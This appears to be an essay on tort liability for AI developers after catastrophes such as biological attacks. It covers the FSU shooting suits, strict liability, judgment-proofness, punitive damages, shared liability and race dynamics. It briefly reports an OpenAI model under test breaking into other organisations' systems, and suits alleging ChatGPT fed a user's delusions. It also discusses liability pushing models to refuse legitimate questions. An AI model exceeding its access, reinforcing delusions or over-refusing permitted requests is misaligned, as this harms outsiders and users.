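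OpenAI's defences in suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University address the steps of a claim by one victim's widow. The company says it could not have known the gunman's plan and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The widow has also had to answer a free-speech defence (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). After the plaintiffs amended their claims, OpenAI asked the court in November to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

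Two other suits concern victims whom the user knew. The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions about her. In April 2026 a federal judge let a separate suit for the son's estate continue alongside it, without ruling on who was to blame (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In the other suit, a woman says that her former partner used ChatGPT while stalking her. Her complaint, reproduced in Reason's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), alleges that OpenAI's system flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, that an employee restored his account the next day, and that the company did nothing after she warned it herself.

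These plaintiffs allege that OpenAI had warning signs about a particular person, an advantage that victims of a biological attack might lack. But they may have a harder time proving factual cause, because a gunman needs little expertise and can find most facts elsewhere, whereas a biological attacker may depend on help that is hard to get. The widow could therefore still win even if OpenAI won the shooting cases. A ruling that OpenAI should have called the police would also not establish that a developer must build better biology filters.

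### Is a model a product?

Product liability would let the widow focus on a defect in the model instead of the developer's conduct. The judge in *Garcia* held that the chatbot was a product. Ramakrishnan writes that no state court has clearly settled whether software in general is a product or a service, and that courts have split over social media platforms.

Product liability helps victims less than the label "strict" suggests, because the usual test for a bad design compares its risks with its benefits, much as negligence does. In California, victims have the advantage that once they show the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. But a model that correctly answers a biology question has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, so the widow would have to argue that the lack of a safeguard was the defect.

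Product liability also applies only when someone sells or distributes a product. If a thief stole the model, or if the model caused harm while the developer was using it internally, the widow would need to rely on a negligence claim.

European Union legislation has settled part of the question. The revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, judges may presume a defect or causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the company's liability. Victims must still connect the harm to a defective model, and the directive covers death, injury and damage to property or data, but not general economic losses. The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive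 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

### The dispute over strict liability

Under strict liability, a developer would have to pay the victims even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. American law already applies this rule to some activities, such as keeping a pet tiger or blasting with dynamite. Weil, who gives these examples in *Your AI Breaks It?*, would extend the rule to frontier AI.

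Weil's main argument is that in negligence cases, courts consider how carefully someone acted but rarely whether they should have been doing the activity at all. A lorry driver who takes a longer route for the scenery puts more pedestrians at risk, but no court will find the detour negligent if he drove carefully. Weil argues that if no known precaution can make a model safe, victims won't be able to name one that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be careless. In 2014 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

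Porcaro (2026) wrote *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* in July, after an OpenAI model under test had broken into other organisations' computer systems. He argues that safeguards will always be imperfect, and that strict liability would spare judges and juries from having to decide what cutting-edge research implies about reasonable care. He concedes that courts have traditionally reserved strict liability for physical harm, which makes data theft an awkward fit. That problem would not arise with a biological attack, because the harm would be physical.

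The developer would have other defenses. Courts have generally refused to apply strict liability to those who sell a dangerous item rather than use it, and they don't apply it to activities in common usage. As more companies build models with dangerous abilities, developers will find it easier to argue that building them is common.

Opponents also compare models with general-purpose computers. Nobody expects a laptop maker to compensate the victims of every fraud committed on a laptop. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to steal from a crypto wallet. A developer that had to pay for the theft might stop the model from teaching programming, even though most learners are honest. Supporters of strict liability answer that governments could subsidise AI's benefits directly. But Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy would not remove the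 developer's reason to refuse any question that might lead to a lawsuit.

The comparison with computers is convincing for programming lessons but less so for weapons. A laptop maker cannot see what its customers type, whereas a developer that hosts a model can refuse particular requests, watch for suspicious patterns and reserve some abilities for users it has checked. A rule limited to the most dangerous biological abilities would not affect programming lessons. Those abilities would be hard to define, since the same laboratory advice may help both a vaccine researcher and an attacker.

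Dean Ball, in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, fears that broad tort liability would halt the dynamism of American software. He leans toward contracts, which AI systems might one day negotiate for each customer and which could include compensation for bystanders. He acknowledges that such contracts would probably not cover catastrophes. Pigou's point about factory smoke applies to these contracts too, since the victims would not be parties to them. Ball also thinks that liability of any kind only weakly encourages companies to guard against extreme events, because managers tend to ignore such losses.

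Strict liability would remove only part of the widow's burden of proof. She would no longer have to show that the developer was careless, or that a particular missing safeguard would have prevented the attack. But she would still have to identify the model and show that the attack could not have happened without it, and those may be the hardest parts of her case. Weil also proposes punitive damages for near misses, to address harms too large for a developer to pay for.

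### Open-weight models

Causation is even harder to prove if the attacker used an open-weight model. The attacker can run it on a private computer, so the developer has no conversations to hand over, and investigators may never learn which model it was. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer may therefore reduce its chance of paying by choosing the riskier form of release. He thinks negligence law counteracts this incentive better than strict liability, because releasing the weights without good reason can itself count as carelessness.

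The widow has a reasonable argument on that question, because after an open release the developer can't monitor users or take the model back. Someone other than the attacker may have removed the safeguards, which would put another person's act between the developer and the harm, but developers know that people remove safeguards. A jury would also hear about the benefits of open release, such as independent safety research and more competition.

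Product liability may not apply if the developer gave the model away without a commercial motive, and the EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Chinese companies also release many of the best open-weight models, and victims who win in an American court may find it hard to enforce the judgment in China.

### Bills to extend or limit liability

Legislators could settle some of these questions before a disaster happens. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 federal bill, would let people sue AI developers on product liability principles. In Illinois, SB 3502 would set rules for product liability suits over defective AI design, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3502* (2026). California has already barred defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. That ban would not help much after a biological attack, since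 the developer would blame the attacker and not the model.

Because tort law belongs mainly to the states, Congress could also stop such efforts. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) argued against a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI rules. Kevin Frazier, another legal scholar, supported the ban because, in his view, differing state rules would hold back innovation and burden small developers. The American Law Institute, which publishes the *Restatements*, has been drafting principles on civil liability for AI since October 2024. These principles could guide judges but would not bind them.

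Illinois's SB 3444 would limit liability instead. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" from a frontier model unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). To qualify, the company would also have to publish safety and transparency reports (Tolomia, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, 2026). The bill would block the widow's negligence claim in Illinois, since carelessness falls short of recklessness. Because the bill covers only critical harms, a careless developer could still owe damages for a single death, but not for a mass-casualty attack.

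OpenAI supported SB 3444. Anthropic backed SB 3261, which would require safety plans and incident reports and make developers liable for certain harms to children. Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, and it was still in committee in April 2026 (PPC Land, 2026).

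## What happens when the damage is more than the developer can pay?

Even if the widow and every other victim won in court, they could collect only what the developer had. The largest AI developers could now pay for a $20 billion disaster, but none could pay for a pandemic. Cutler and Summers estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, which is more than any company is worth. A party that cannot pay the full damages it owes is judgment-proof, and this affects its behaviour before anyone sues. A company that would go bankrupt after $1 trillion of damage has nothing more to lose if the damage reaches $16 trillion, so it has no financial reason to spend money on preventing the other $15 trillion.

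### Losses beyond bankruptcy

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gave the standard analysis. Someone with $30,000 loses the same amount whether an accident does $30,000 or $100,000 of damage. Shavell also considers an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the utility can lose only its $100 million. It may therefore build a plant that society would be better off without, and then spend too little on running it safely.

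Suppose that a developer's care costs $x$ a year. The yearly chance of a disaster, $p(x)$, falls as the developer takes more care, and a disaster does harm $H$. Society does best when the cost of care plus the expected harm,

$$x + p(x)\,H,$$

is as small as possible. The developer counts only what it expects to pay. Let $W$ be its payable wealth, the most that victims could collect from it, and $q$ the chance that a court holds it liable after a disaster. The developer then seeks the smallest value of

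$$x + p(x)\cdot q\cdot \min(H, W),$$

where $\min(H, W)$ is the smaller of the harm and the wealth.

Shavell's model does not include $q$. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* separates two problems that economists had often treated as one. A judgment-proof injurer has too little money to pay, while a "disappearing defendant" may escape the lawsuit. For an AI developer, $q$ combines all the obstacles in the widow's case.

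For society, the developer should keep spending on care until another dollar prevents only a dollar of expected harm ($-p'(x)\,H = 1$). The developer stops when another dollar saves it only a dollar in expected payments ($-p'(x)\cdot q\cdot\min(H,W) = 1$). If $q$ is below 1 or $W$ is below $H$, it stops too early. Shavell proves that under strict liability, care increases with wealth, and that an injurer with few enough assets takes no care.

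*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports strong evidence of the effect outside AI, in studies of environmental damage. The paper also notes that if a disaster bankrupted a company, any money it had saved on safety would go to the victims, so safety spending effectively costs the company slightly less than the amount it spends. But for a disaster with a yearly chance of 0.3%, this discount is at most about 0.3%.

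### A safeguard that costs $300 million

As a hypothetical example, suppose a disaster would do $16 trillion of harm, the developer can pay at most $1 trillion, and it has a 10% chance of being held liable. If the disaster happens, the developer expects to pay 10% of $1 trillion, or $100 billion, which is about 0.6% of the harm.

Suppose a safeguard would cut the yearly chance of the disaster by 1 in 10,000. That reduction would be worth $1.6 billion a year to society but only $10 million a year to the developer. If the safeguard costs $300 million a year, its benefit to society would be more than five times its cost, but the developer would lose $290 million a year by buying it. The table varies one assumption at a time.

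| Harm | Payable wealth | Chance of liability | Yearly value to society | Yearly value to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $16 trillion | $1 trillion | 10% | $1.6 billion | $10 million |
| $16 trillion | $1 trillion | 100% | $1.6 billion | $100 million |
| $16 trillion | $16 trillion | 10% | $1.6 billion | $160 million |
| $20 billion | $1 trillion | 10% | $2 million | $200,000 |
| $20 billion | $1 trillion | 100% | $2 million | $2 million |

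Making liability certain raises the safeguard's value to the developer tenfold, to $100 million. If the developer could instead pay for all the damage, but the chance of liability stayed at 10%, the value would be $160 million. Neither is enough to make the developer buy the safeguard, so for a disaster of this size, both problems need fixing.

If the harm is $20 billion and liability is certain, the developer can pay for all of it, so it values the safeguard as much as society does. Neither would spend $300 million to prevent that disaster alone. At this scale, any gap between the two valuations comes from how hard it is for claimants to win in court.

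### Care and the decision to release

Shavell finds that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose that the yearly chance of the $16 trillion disaster is 0.1% without the safeguard and 0.09% with it, and that a careless developer is certain to lose in court. Under strict liability, the safeguard saves the developer only $100 million a year, because the developer would still have to pay if the disaster happened anyway. Under negligence, a developer that has taken proper care owes nothing. If proper care includes the safeguard, buying it saves the developer the entire expected payment, which is 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion a year, so the developer spends the $300 million.

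This is an argument against relying on strict liability alone for the largest disasters, but it holds only if the developer is likely enough to be held liable. At a 10% chance of liability, the expected payment is only $100 million, and the developer again does without the safeguard. Shavell also assumes that courts know how much care is best. If Weil is right that victims often can't name the precaution a developer should have taken, a court may never require it.

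Developers also decide whether to release a model at all. Suppose a model would earn its developer $5 billion a year before the cost of proper care, which is $1 billion a year. Even with that care, the model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing the $16 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $16 billion a year, so the release makes society worse off unless the model brings outsiders at least $12 billion a year in benefits. But even under strict liability with certain enforcement, the developer expects to pay only $1 billion a year in damages, so it releases the model and expects to earn $3 billion a year. Under negligence, it expects to pay no damages and earn $4 billion a year, unless a court treats the release itself as careless.

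### What the developers could pay today

Anthropic is the easiest developer to check, because going public in November 2026 required it to publish its accounts. It ended its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026). That figure includes shares promised to employees. The shares already issued were worth about $1.3 trillion.

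The company has much less than this in cash. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The public offering was due to raise about $79.4 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and a private sale of shares to Nvidia, Microsoft and others raised $26 billion. Together these come to about $237 billion, before subtracting anything Anthropic has spent since September.

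Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion within a year. Its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, but it had an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Its net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*.

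Anthropic could pay $20 billion out of its cash. If it owed $16 trillion, all its cash would cover about 1.5% of the damages. It could try to sell more shares, but investors value those shares for the profits they expect from its models, and would expect much less after a pandemic traced to one of those models. If the company went bankrupt, the victims would usually have to share what was left with suppliers whose contracts it had broken. Insurance would add something, but Anthropic tells investors that its cover may be insufficient, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

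Market value may be a better measure of incentives than cash, because it is what shareholders stand to lose. Trout criticises the standard model for ignoring future profits, and a share price includes the profits investors expect. If Anthropic had $1.75 trillion at stake and were certain to be held liable, the safeguard in the example would be worth $175 million a year to it, still well below what the safeguard costs. Only a company with more than $3 trillion at stake would buy it, and only if liability were close to certain. Microsoft, which Marketplace values at $3.8 trillion, has that much at stake. But even Apple, the most valuable company in the S&P 500 at $5.1 trillion, is worth less than a third of $16 trillion.

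OpenAI is harder to assess because its shares don't trade publicly. Investors valued it at $500 billion in October 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025), but that figure is probably out of date. In June 2026 the company filed confidentially for a share offering, and it may list in 2027, according to Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari* (2026). Hindustan Times reports that its revenue was running at about $40 billion a year. A $20 billion judgment would equal about half a year's revenue, and OpenAI could probably raise that much from investors if they still believed in its future.

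### Trout's $20 billion test

Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, asked in December 2025 whether the main developers could pay $20 billion. He chose that sum because he thinks it is about the most insurance any company can buy. It is not an estimate of what an AI disaster would cost.

Trout found it extremely unlikely that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would be judgment-proof at that level. Each had net assets and yearly revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and a market value in the low trillions. The result surprised him because he had earlier presented judgment-proofness as the industry's main problem. He now thinks other pressures on developers matter at least as much. For example, he doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an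 accident.

Trout thought it plausible that $20 billion would bankrupt many of the start-ups, but his figures for the largest, Anthropic, are now far too low. He put its value at about $60 billion and its revenue at about $2 billion a year. Its value has since risen almost thirtyfold, and by July 2026 its revenue was running at $65 billion a year. Trout had expected something like this, writing that the start-ups would probably end up either "very judgment-proof or not at all".

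His conclusion still seems right for smaller companies. In 2025 he put the value of the French developer Mistral at about $6 billion and the annual revenue of the Canadian developer Cohere at about $100 million. These figures may also have grown, but a company worth $6 billion can't pay $20 billion. With a 10% chance of liability, such a company would value the safeguard in the example at $60,000 a year.

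For a small developer of open-weight models, even 10% may be too high, since attacks with such models are hard to trace. The developers with the fewest assets may therefore also be the hardest to sue. A large company can get some of the same protection by putting a risky business into a subsidiary with few assets, because courts only sometimes let victims collect from the parent.

### Punitive damages for warning events

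Since nobody can collect trillions of dollars from a bankrupt company, Weil proposes charging developers earlier. Courts would award punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victims' losses, when a smaller disaster reveals the risk of an uninsurable one. Suppose an attacker uses a model to make a pathogen but bungles the release, and it sickens a few dozen people without spreading. The developer can easily compensate those victims, but Weil would also make it pay for the risk that the attack would become a pandemic.

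A simplified version of the calculation shows how this could work. Let $p_c$ be the yearly chance of the catastrophe and $p_w$ the yearly chance of a warning event. To make the developer bear the part of the harm that it could never pay after a catastrophe, each warning event should cost it

$$D = \frac{p_c\,(H - W)}{p_w}.$$

With the earlier figures, $p_c$ is 0.1% and $H - W$ is $15 trillion, so the part of the expected harm that the developer can't pay for is $15 billion a year. If a warning event happens once in ten years on average, $D$ is $150 billion, which a developer worth $1 trillion could pay.

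The developer would now buy the $300 million safeguard if courts always held it liable and calculated the risk correctly. The safeguard cuts $p_c$ by a tenth, which saves the developer $1.5 billion a year in expected punitive damages and $100 million in ordinary damages. The total of $1.6 billion equals the safeguard's value to society.

A developer might prevent only the warning events. Suppose a new filter stops clumsy amateurs but not trained biologists, so that warning events become ten times rarer while the chance of a pandemic stays the same. If courts kept charging $150 billion per event, the developer's expected bill would fall from $15 billion to $1.5 billion a year, even though the public was hardly any safer. If they recalculated the charge, $D$, it would rise to $1.5 trillion, more than the company could pay.

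Weil accepts that this is a problem. He would award punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. The filter against amateurs would then save the developer little money, because the events it prevents would lead to only small awards. But some catastrophes would then have no earlier event for which a court could award punitive damages. Weil concedes that his proposal works poorly if developers expect warning events to be rare.

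Biological attacks may be a case of this kind. Novices are the most likely to make a series of failed attempts, while an expert helped by a model might succeed the first time. Failed attempts are also a warning only if outsiders notice them, and the authorities did not recognise Aum Shinrikyo's failed biological attacks at the time.

Courts would also struggle to decide how much to award. In Parry and colleagues' survey, the middle half of forecasts for a large outbreak spanned a factor of 200. Since $D$ rises in proportion to $p_c$, the same warning event could justify an award of $1 billion or $200 billion, depending on which forecaster the court believed.

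Current American law is also an obstacle. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to change these rules, but a statute could not simply override the constitutional limit on punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that they should rarely exceed nine times the ordinary damages. If a bungled attack did $100 million of damage, an award of $150 billion would be 1,500 times that amount.

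Even a perfect version of the scheme would mainly prevent harm rather than compensate for it. The punitive damages would go to the victims of the warning event or to the state, and the victims of a later pandemic would still be seeking compensation from a bankrupt company.

### Making competitors pay the rest

Another remedy would increase the money available after a catastrophe. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if one developer causes more damage than it can pay for, the other frontier developers should have to pay the rest. He bases this on the guaranty associations of American states, through which the surviving insurers in a state pay the claims of one that has failed. Shavell's earlier list of remedies included a more general version, extending liability to others who have a relationship with the injurer.

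Suppose that the responsible developer can pay $1 trillion and its competitors another $7 trillion. Together they would pay half the damage from a $16 trillion disaster, instead of the sixteenth that the developer could pay alone. If liability were certain, the $300 million safeguard would still be worth $100 million a year to the developer that could install it, but $700 million to its competitors. The competitors would have good reason to press the developer to install it, or even to help pay for it.

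In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman suggests that companies might respond by sharing safety tools or by forming a mutual insurer, as large American law firms have done. They might also agree on common safety practices and outside audits. He would add an exemption from antitrust law if such agreements needed one.

Under Shavell's condition, liability should extend to other parties only if they have money at stake and some control over the injurer. Large AI companies have money at stake, but their control over one another is doubtful, because developers keep much of their work secret and can't order changes to a competitor's model. A law would probably have to give them rights to inspect one another's work and object to it. It would also have to specify who belongs to the scheme. Leaving out small developers would exclude those least able to pay, but including them would give large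 companies a reason to push small ones out of the market. Foreign developers might refuse to pay or to accept inspections.

Dividing the cost among companies is also difficult. Friedman wants riskier companies to pay more, and suggests estimating risk from computing power, the number of parameters in a company's models and its revenue from AI. These mostly measure size, so a developer that doubled its spending on biology filters would owe the same share as before. To reward care, the formula would also need to measure safety practices.

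The obvious objection is moral hazard, since a developer might take less care if its competitors will pay for its disasters. Friedman's main reply is that competitors should pay only after the responsible developer has run out of money. In the example, that developer would lose its $1 trillion with or without the scheme, so the scheme would not weaken its incentive to be careful.

Friedman sees a drawback in waiting for bankruptcy, because the failing company might be close to an important safety discovery, or a less scrupulous competitor might buy its technology. He therefore considers making the others pay sooner, for instance above a fixed sum. This would bring back the moral hazard. If the others paid everything above $200 billion, the responsible developer would value the safeguard at $20 million a year instead of $100 million. Friedman suggests treating the others' payments as loans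 to the developer, which would restore much of the incentive if the developer survived and could repay them.

He also argues that the present system already has moral hazard, because a judgment-proof company takes risks at the public's expense. His scheme would move that cost to other AI companies, which are better placed than the public to notice recklessness and resist it. This is a good reply for losses the scheme can cover, but in the example the public would still bear half the loss.

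Friedman acknowledges that the scheme also depends on courts finding someone liable. With a 10% chance of liability, the safeguard would be worth $80 million a year to the whole industry, so the companies would not buy it for $300 million even if they shared the cost.

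## Do developers have reasons of their own to prevent such harm?

Even a developer that escaped every lawsuit over a biological attack would have reasons to prevent one. Its executives, staff and shareholders could lose their lives, the company, their reputations or work they believe in. Some of these motives have changed what developers do. But for disasters short of human extinction, they seem too weak to make developers give full weight to the harm to strangers, and competition weakens them further.

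### One life among billions

Critics of the externality argument point out that AI that killed everyone would also kill the people who built it. A rational, well-informed developer would therefore have no reason to race towards that outcome. On this view, developers may act unwisely mainly because nobody can predict what widespread use of AI will do over decades, rather than because others will bear the consequences. Policymakers would then have more reason to support research than to impose a tax, which is a remedy for externalities.

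How well self-interest protects the public depends on the size of the disaster. An executive who owns 1% of a developer would bear $3 million a year of the cost of the $300 million safeguard from the earlier example, which cuts the yearly chance of a disaster by 1 in 10,000. If the disaster is a pandemic that kills one person in 1,000 worldwide, the safeguard lowers the executive's own risk of death by 1 in 10 million a year, which is worth $1 at $10 million per life. Across the world's 8 billion people, it prevents 800 expected deaths a year, worth $8 billion at the same rate.

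The critics' argument is weakest for a regional attack. If an attacker kills 10,000 people in a city where the developer has no office, probably nobody at the company dies. The company's losses then depend on courts, customers and politicians.

This personal motive is strongest for extinction, because the executive faces the same risk as everyone else. Removing a 1-in-10,000 risk of death is still worth only $1,000 at the rate above, but some insiders think the danger is far greater. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Few people would knowingly accept a one-in-ten chance of death for money. An executive who believed that figure, and thought a safeguard would remove the risk, would pay for the safeguard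 out of self-interest alone.

Even an executive who shares the danger has more to gain than the public does. If all goes well, the executive may become a billionaire, while most other people get cheaper software and perhaps better medicine. Someone with that much to gain may accept a risk that the others would refuse.

Shareholders who own shares in many companies, as index funds do, have a broader interest in avoiding a pandemic because it would hurt their other investments. But share prices are a poor measure of human harm. American shares fell by about a third in early 2020 and passed their old peak that August, while COVID-19 kept killing people for years.

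The critics are right that ignorance is a problem, but the externality is a problem too. A developer that expects to bear little of a loss also has little reason to pay for research into how likely the loss is.

### Survival, customers and staff

The fear of losing the company is a stronger motive than the fear of dying in a pandemic, but it can make developers either more or less careful. Trout draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a company can go bankrupt because of an accident or because of poor profits. Owners who want to protect future profits may take even more care than society needs if accidents are the main threat, but they cut spending on care if the main threat is poor profits. In 2025 Trout thought many AI start-ups were more threatened by poor profits, since falling behind competitors seemed a more immediate danger than a rare disaster.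 Anthropic's share sale has eased its need for cash, but it now has public shareholders to satisfy.

Developers lose business when customers notice failures, such as a chatbot inventing facts, so competition pushes them to fix those failures. Trout argues that competition doesn't push them to prevent rare catastrophes, because doing so brings no clear advantage over competitors. An honest customer gains no more from a biology filter than any other member of the public, can't easily tell how well it works, and may notice it only when it blocks a legitimate question.

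Employees have more influence because developers compete hard for them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward, and he calls this a "race to the top". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they want the job, which would mislead the other companies about what attracts recruits.

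Staff can also embarrass an employer. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives". Two months earlier, 1,224 employees of frontier developers had signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to create ways to slow AI development. By the count in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they included 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff.

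The letter also shows the limits of what employees can achieve. It describes each company as facing "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause, only the option to slow down later. Many employees also hold shares in their companies, so they stand to gain from fast growth.

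### Mission and control of the company

Some founders say they started their companies to make AI safer, and Anthropic has tried to build that aim into its governance. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh a public purpose against profit. According to its October 2026 filing to go public, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and the trustees may not directly own the company's stock. Through a company they own, the seven co-founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else.

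This structure allows Anthropic's leaders to resist shareholders who want faster growth, but it doesn't oblige them to be cautious. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which reduces but doesn't remove their financial interest. The company can amend the trust's powers. Customers can also move to a competitor, which no voting structure can prevent.

Good intentions would not be enough to prevent such harm, even if every developer had them. Trout cites the "unilateralist's curse", in which several well-meaning parties can each take a dangerous step alone, so the one that most underestimates the danger decides the outcome. If five developers independently judge whether a dangerous model is safe to release, and each has a 10% chance of getting it wrong, the chance that at least one releases it is 41%.

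### The fear of a backlash

A disaster caused by one AI developer could hurt the others too. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a backlash from the public and regulators damaged profits and slowed growth across the American nuclear industry. AI executives fear a similar backlash. Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* reports that leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have been working through scenarios in which a major incident, most likely a cyberattack, turns the public and politicians against AI.

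Each developer therefore has a reason to want the others to be careful. But every company benefits from the industry's reputation whether or not it helps pay to protect it. Suppose that five companies would each lose $200 billion after a disaster, and that one of them could cut the yearly chance of it by 1 in 10,000 for $60 million a year. The reduction is worth $100 million a year to the five together but only $20 million to the company paying for it, so on these grounds that company doesn't buy the safeguard. Trout expects this free-riding to keep developers' level of care well below the best level. The example also leaves out the harm to the public.

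Since 1975, the law had made American nuclear operators share the cost of the largest accidents, much as Friedman proposes for AI developers. But they created an effective body to inspect one another's plants, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, only after the accident at Three Mile Island. Trout considers it an unusually successful case of self-regulation, backed by a government regulator. The institute once got a plant owner's chief executive dismissed by leaking damaging information to the regulator. Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, is still very far from being able to play a similar role.

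Fear of a backlash can also lead companies to prepare for it instead of preventing the accident. Much of the planning that Digital Trends describes concerns briefing Congress so that the companies can influence any rules that follow. OpenAI says its exercises cover a range of scenarios and do not treat any of them as inevitable. Developers would also fear a backlash less if they expected the government to rescue an industry that the economy depended on.

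### Why a careful company may lose to a careless one

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to a prisoner's dilemma. In this problem from game theory, each of two parties does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Suppose two developers, A and B, share a market that yields $10 billion a year in profit. A safeguard costs each $1 billion a year. If only one installs it, the other can release models faster and takes 70% of the market. Each developer that skips the safeguard also adds $1 billion a year to each company's expected losses, through lawsuits, backlash and harm to their own people. The table shows what each company earns, in billions of dollars a year.

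| | B installs the safeguard | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **A installs the safeguard** | A earns 4, B earns 4 | A earns 1, B earns 6 |
| **A skips it** | A earns 6, B earns 1 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

If B installs the safeguard, A earns $6 billion by skipping it and $4 billion by installing it. If B skips it, A earns $3 billion by skipping it and $1 billion by installing it. B faces the same choice, so both skip the safeguard and each earn $3 billion, although each would have earned $4 billion if both had installed it.

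These figures already include the companies' own expected losses, so those losses are not enough to make them use the safeguard. They would be enough if each decision to skip it cost every company more than $3 billion a year in expected losses, instead of $1 billion.

Amodei's race to the top would work by changing the market shares. If a careful company kept half the market, a company that skipped the safeguard would save $1 billion and lose the same amount, so both companies would install it if customers even slightly preferred careful companies. Companies that compete year after year can also deter carelessness by threatening to match it, but only if they can detect it.

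### A race that everyone could lose

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) models a race to build the first transformative AI, in which a disaster would hurt every team equally. Each team chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is $s$, the chance of disaster is $1-s$. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if a competitor wins without one. The "enmity" $e$ is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins, and 1 if it thinks a competitor's victory is as bad as a disaster.

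Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. To overtake, the second team must choose a safety level just below $s-\Delta$, which gives it an expected payoff of about $s-\Delta$. If it lets the leader win, it expects $(1-e)s$. It therefore overtakes whenever $s$ is greater than $\Delta/e$, and the safest level at which the leader can stay in front is

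$$s=\min\left(1,\frac{\Delta}{e}\right).$$

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the enmity is 0.4, the chance falls to 50%. If the enmity is 0.2 or lower, the leader takes every precaution and there is no disaster. Armstrong and colleagues also find that additional teams can increase the danger, as can better information about each team's capability.

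So rational teams can race towards a disaster that would hurt them all if they are averse enough to a competitor winning. A sense of mission can make this worse, because a developer that trusts only itself with powerful AI will be especially averse to a rival winning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei warns that not building AI could leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". City AM reports that Samuel Marks, a researcher who also works at Anthropic, said publicly in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that commercial pressure is one reason they continue.

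The model assumes a single winner, which fits a race to superhuman AI better than it fits today's market, where several developers sell similar products. It also applies more to how long a company tests a new AI system than to whether the company uses a biology filter, which can be added once the system is finished.

### What developers have done voluntarily

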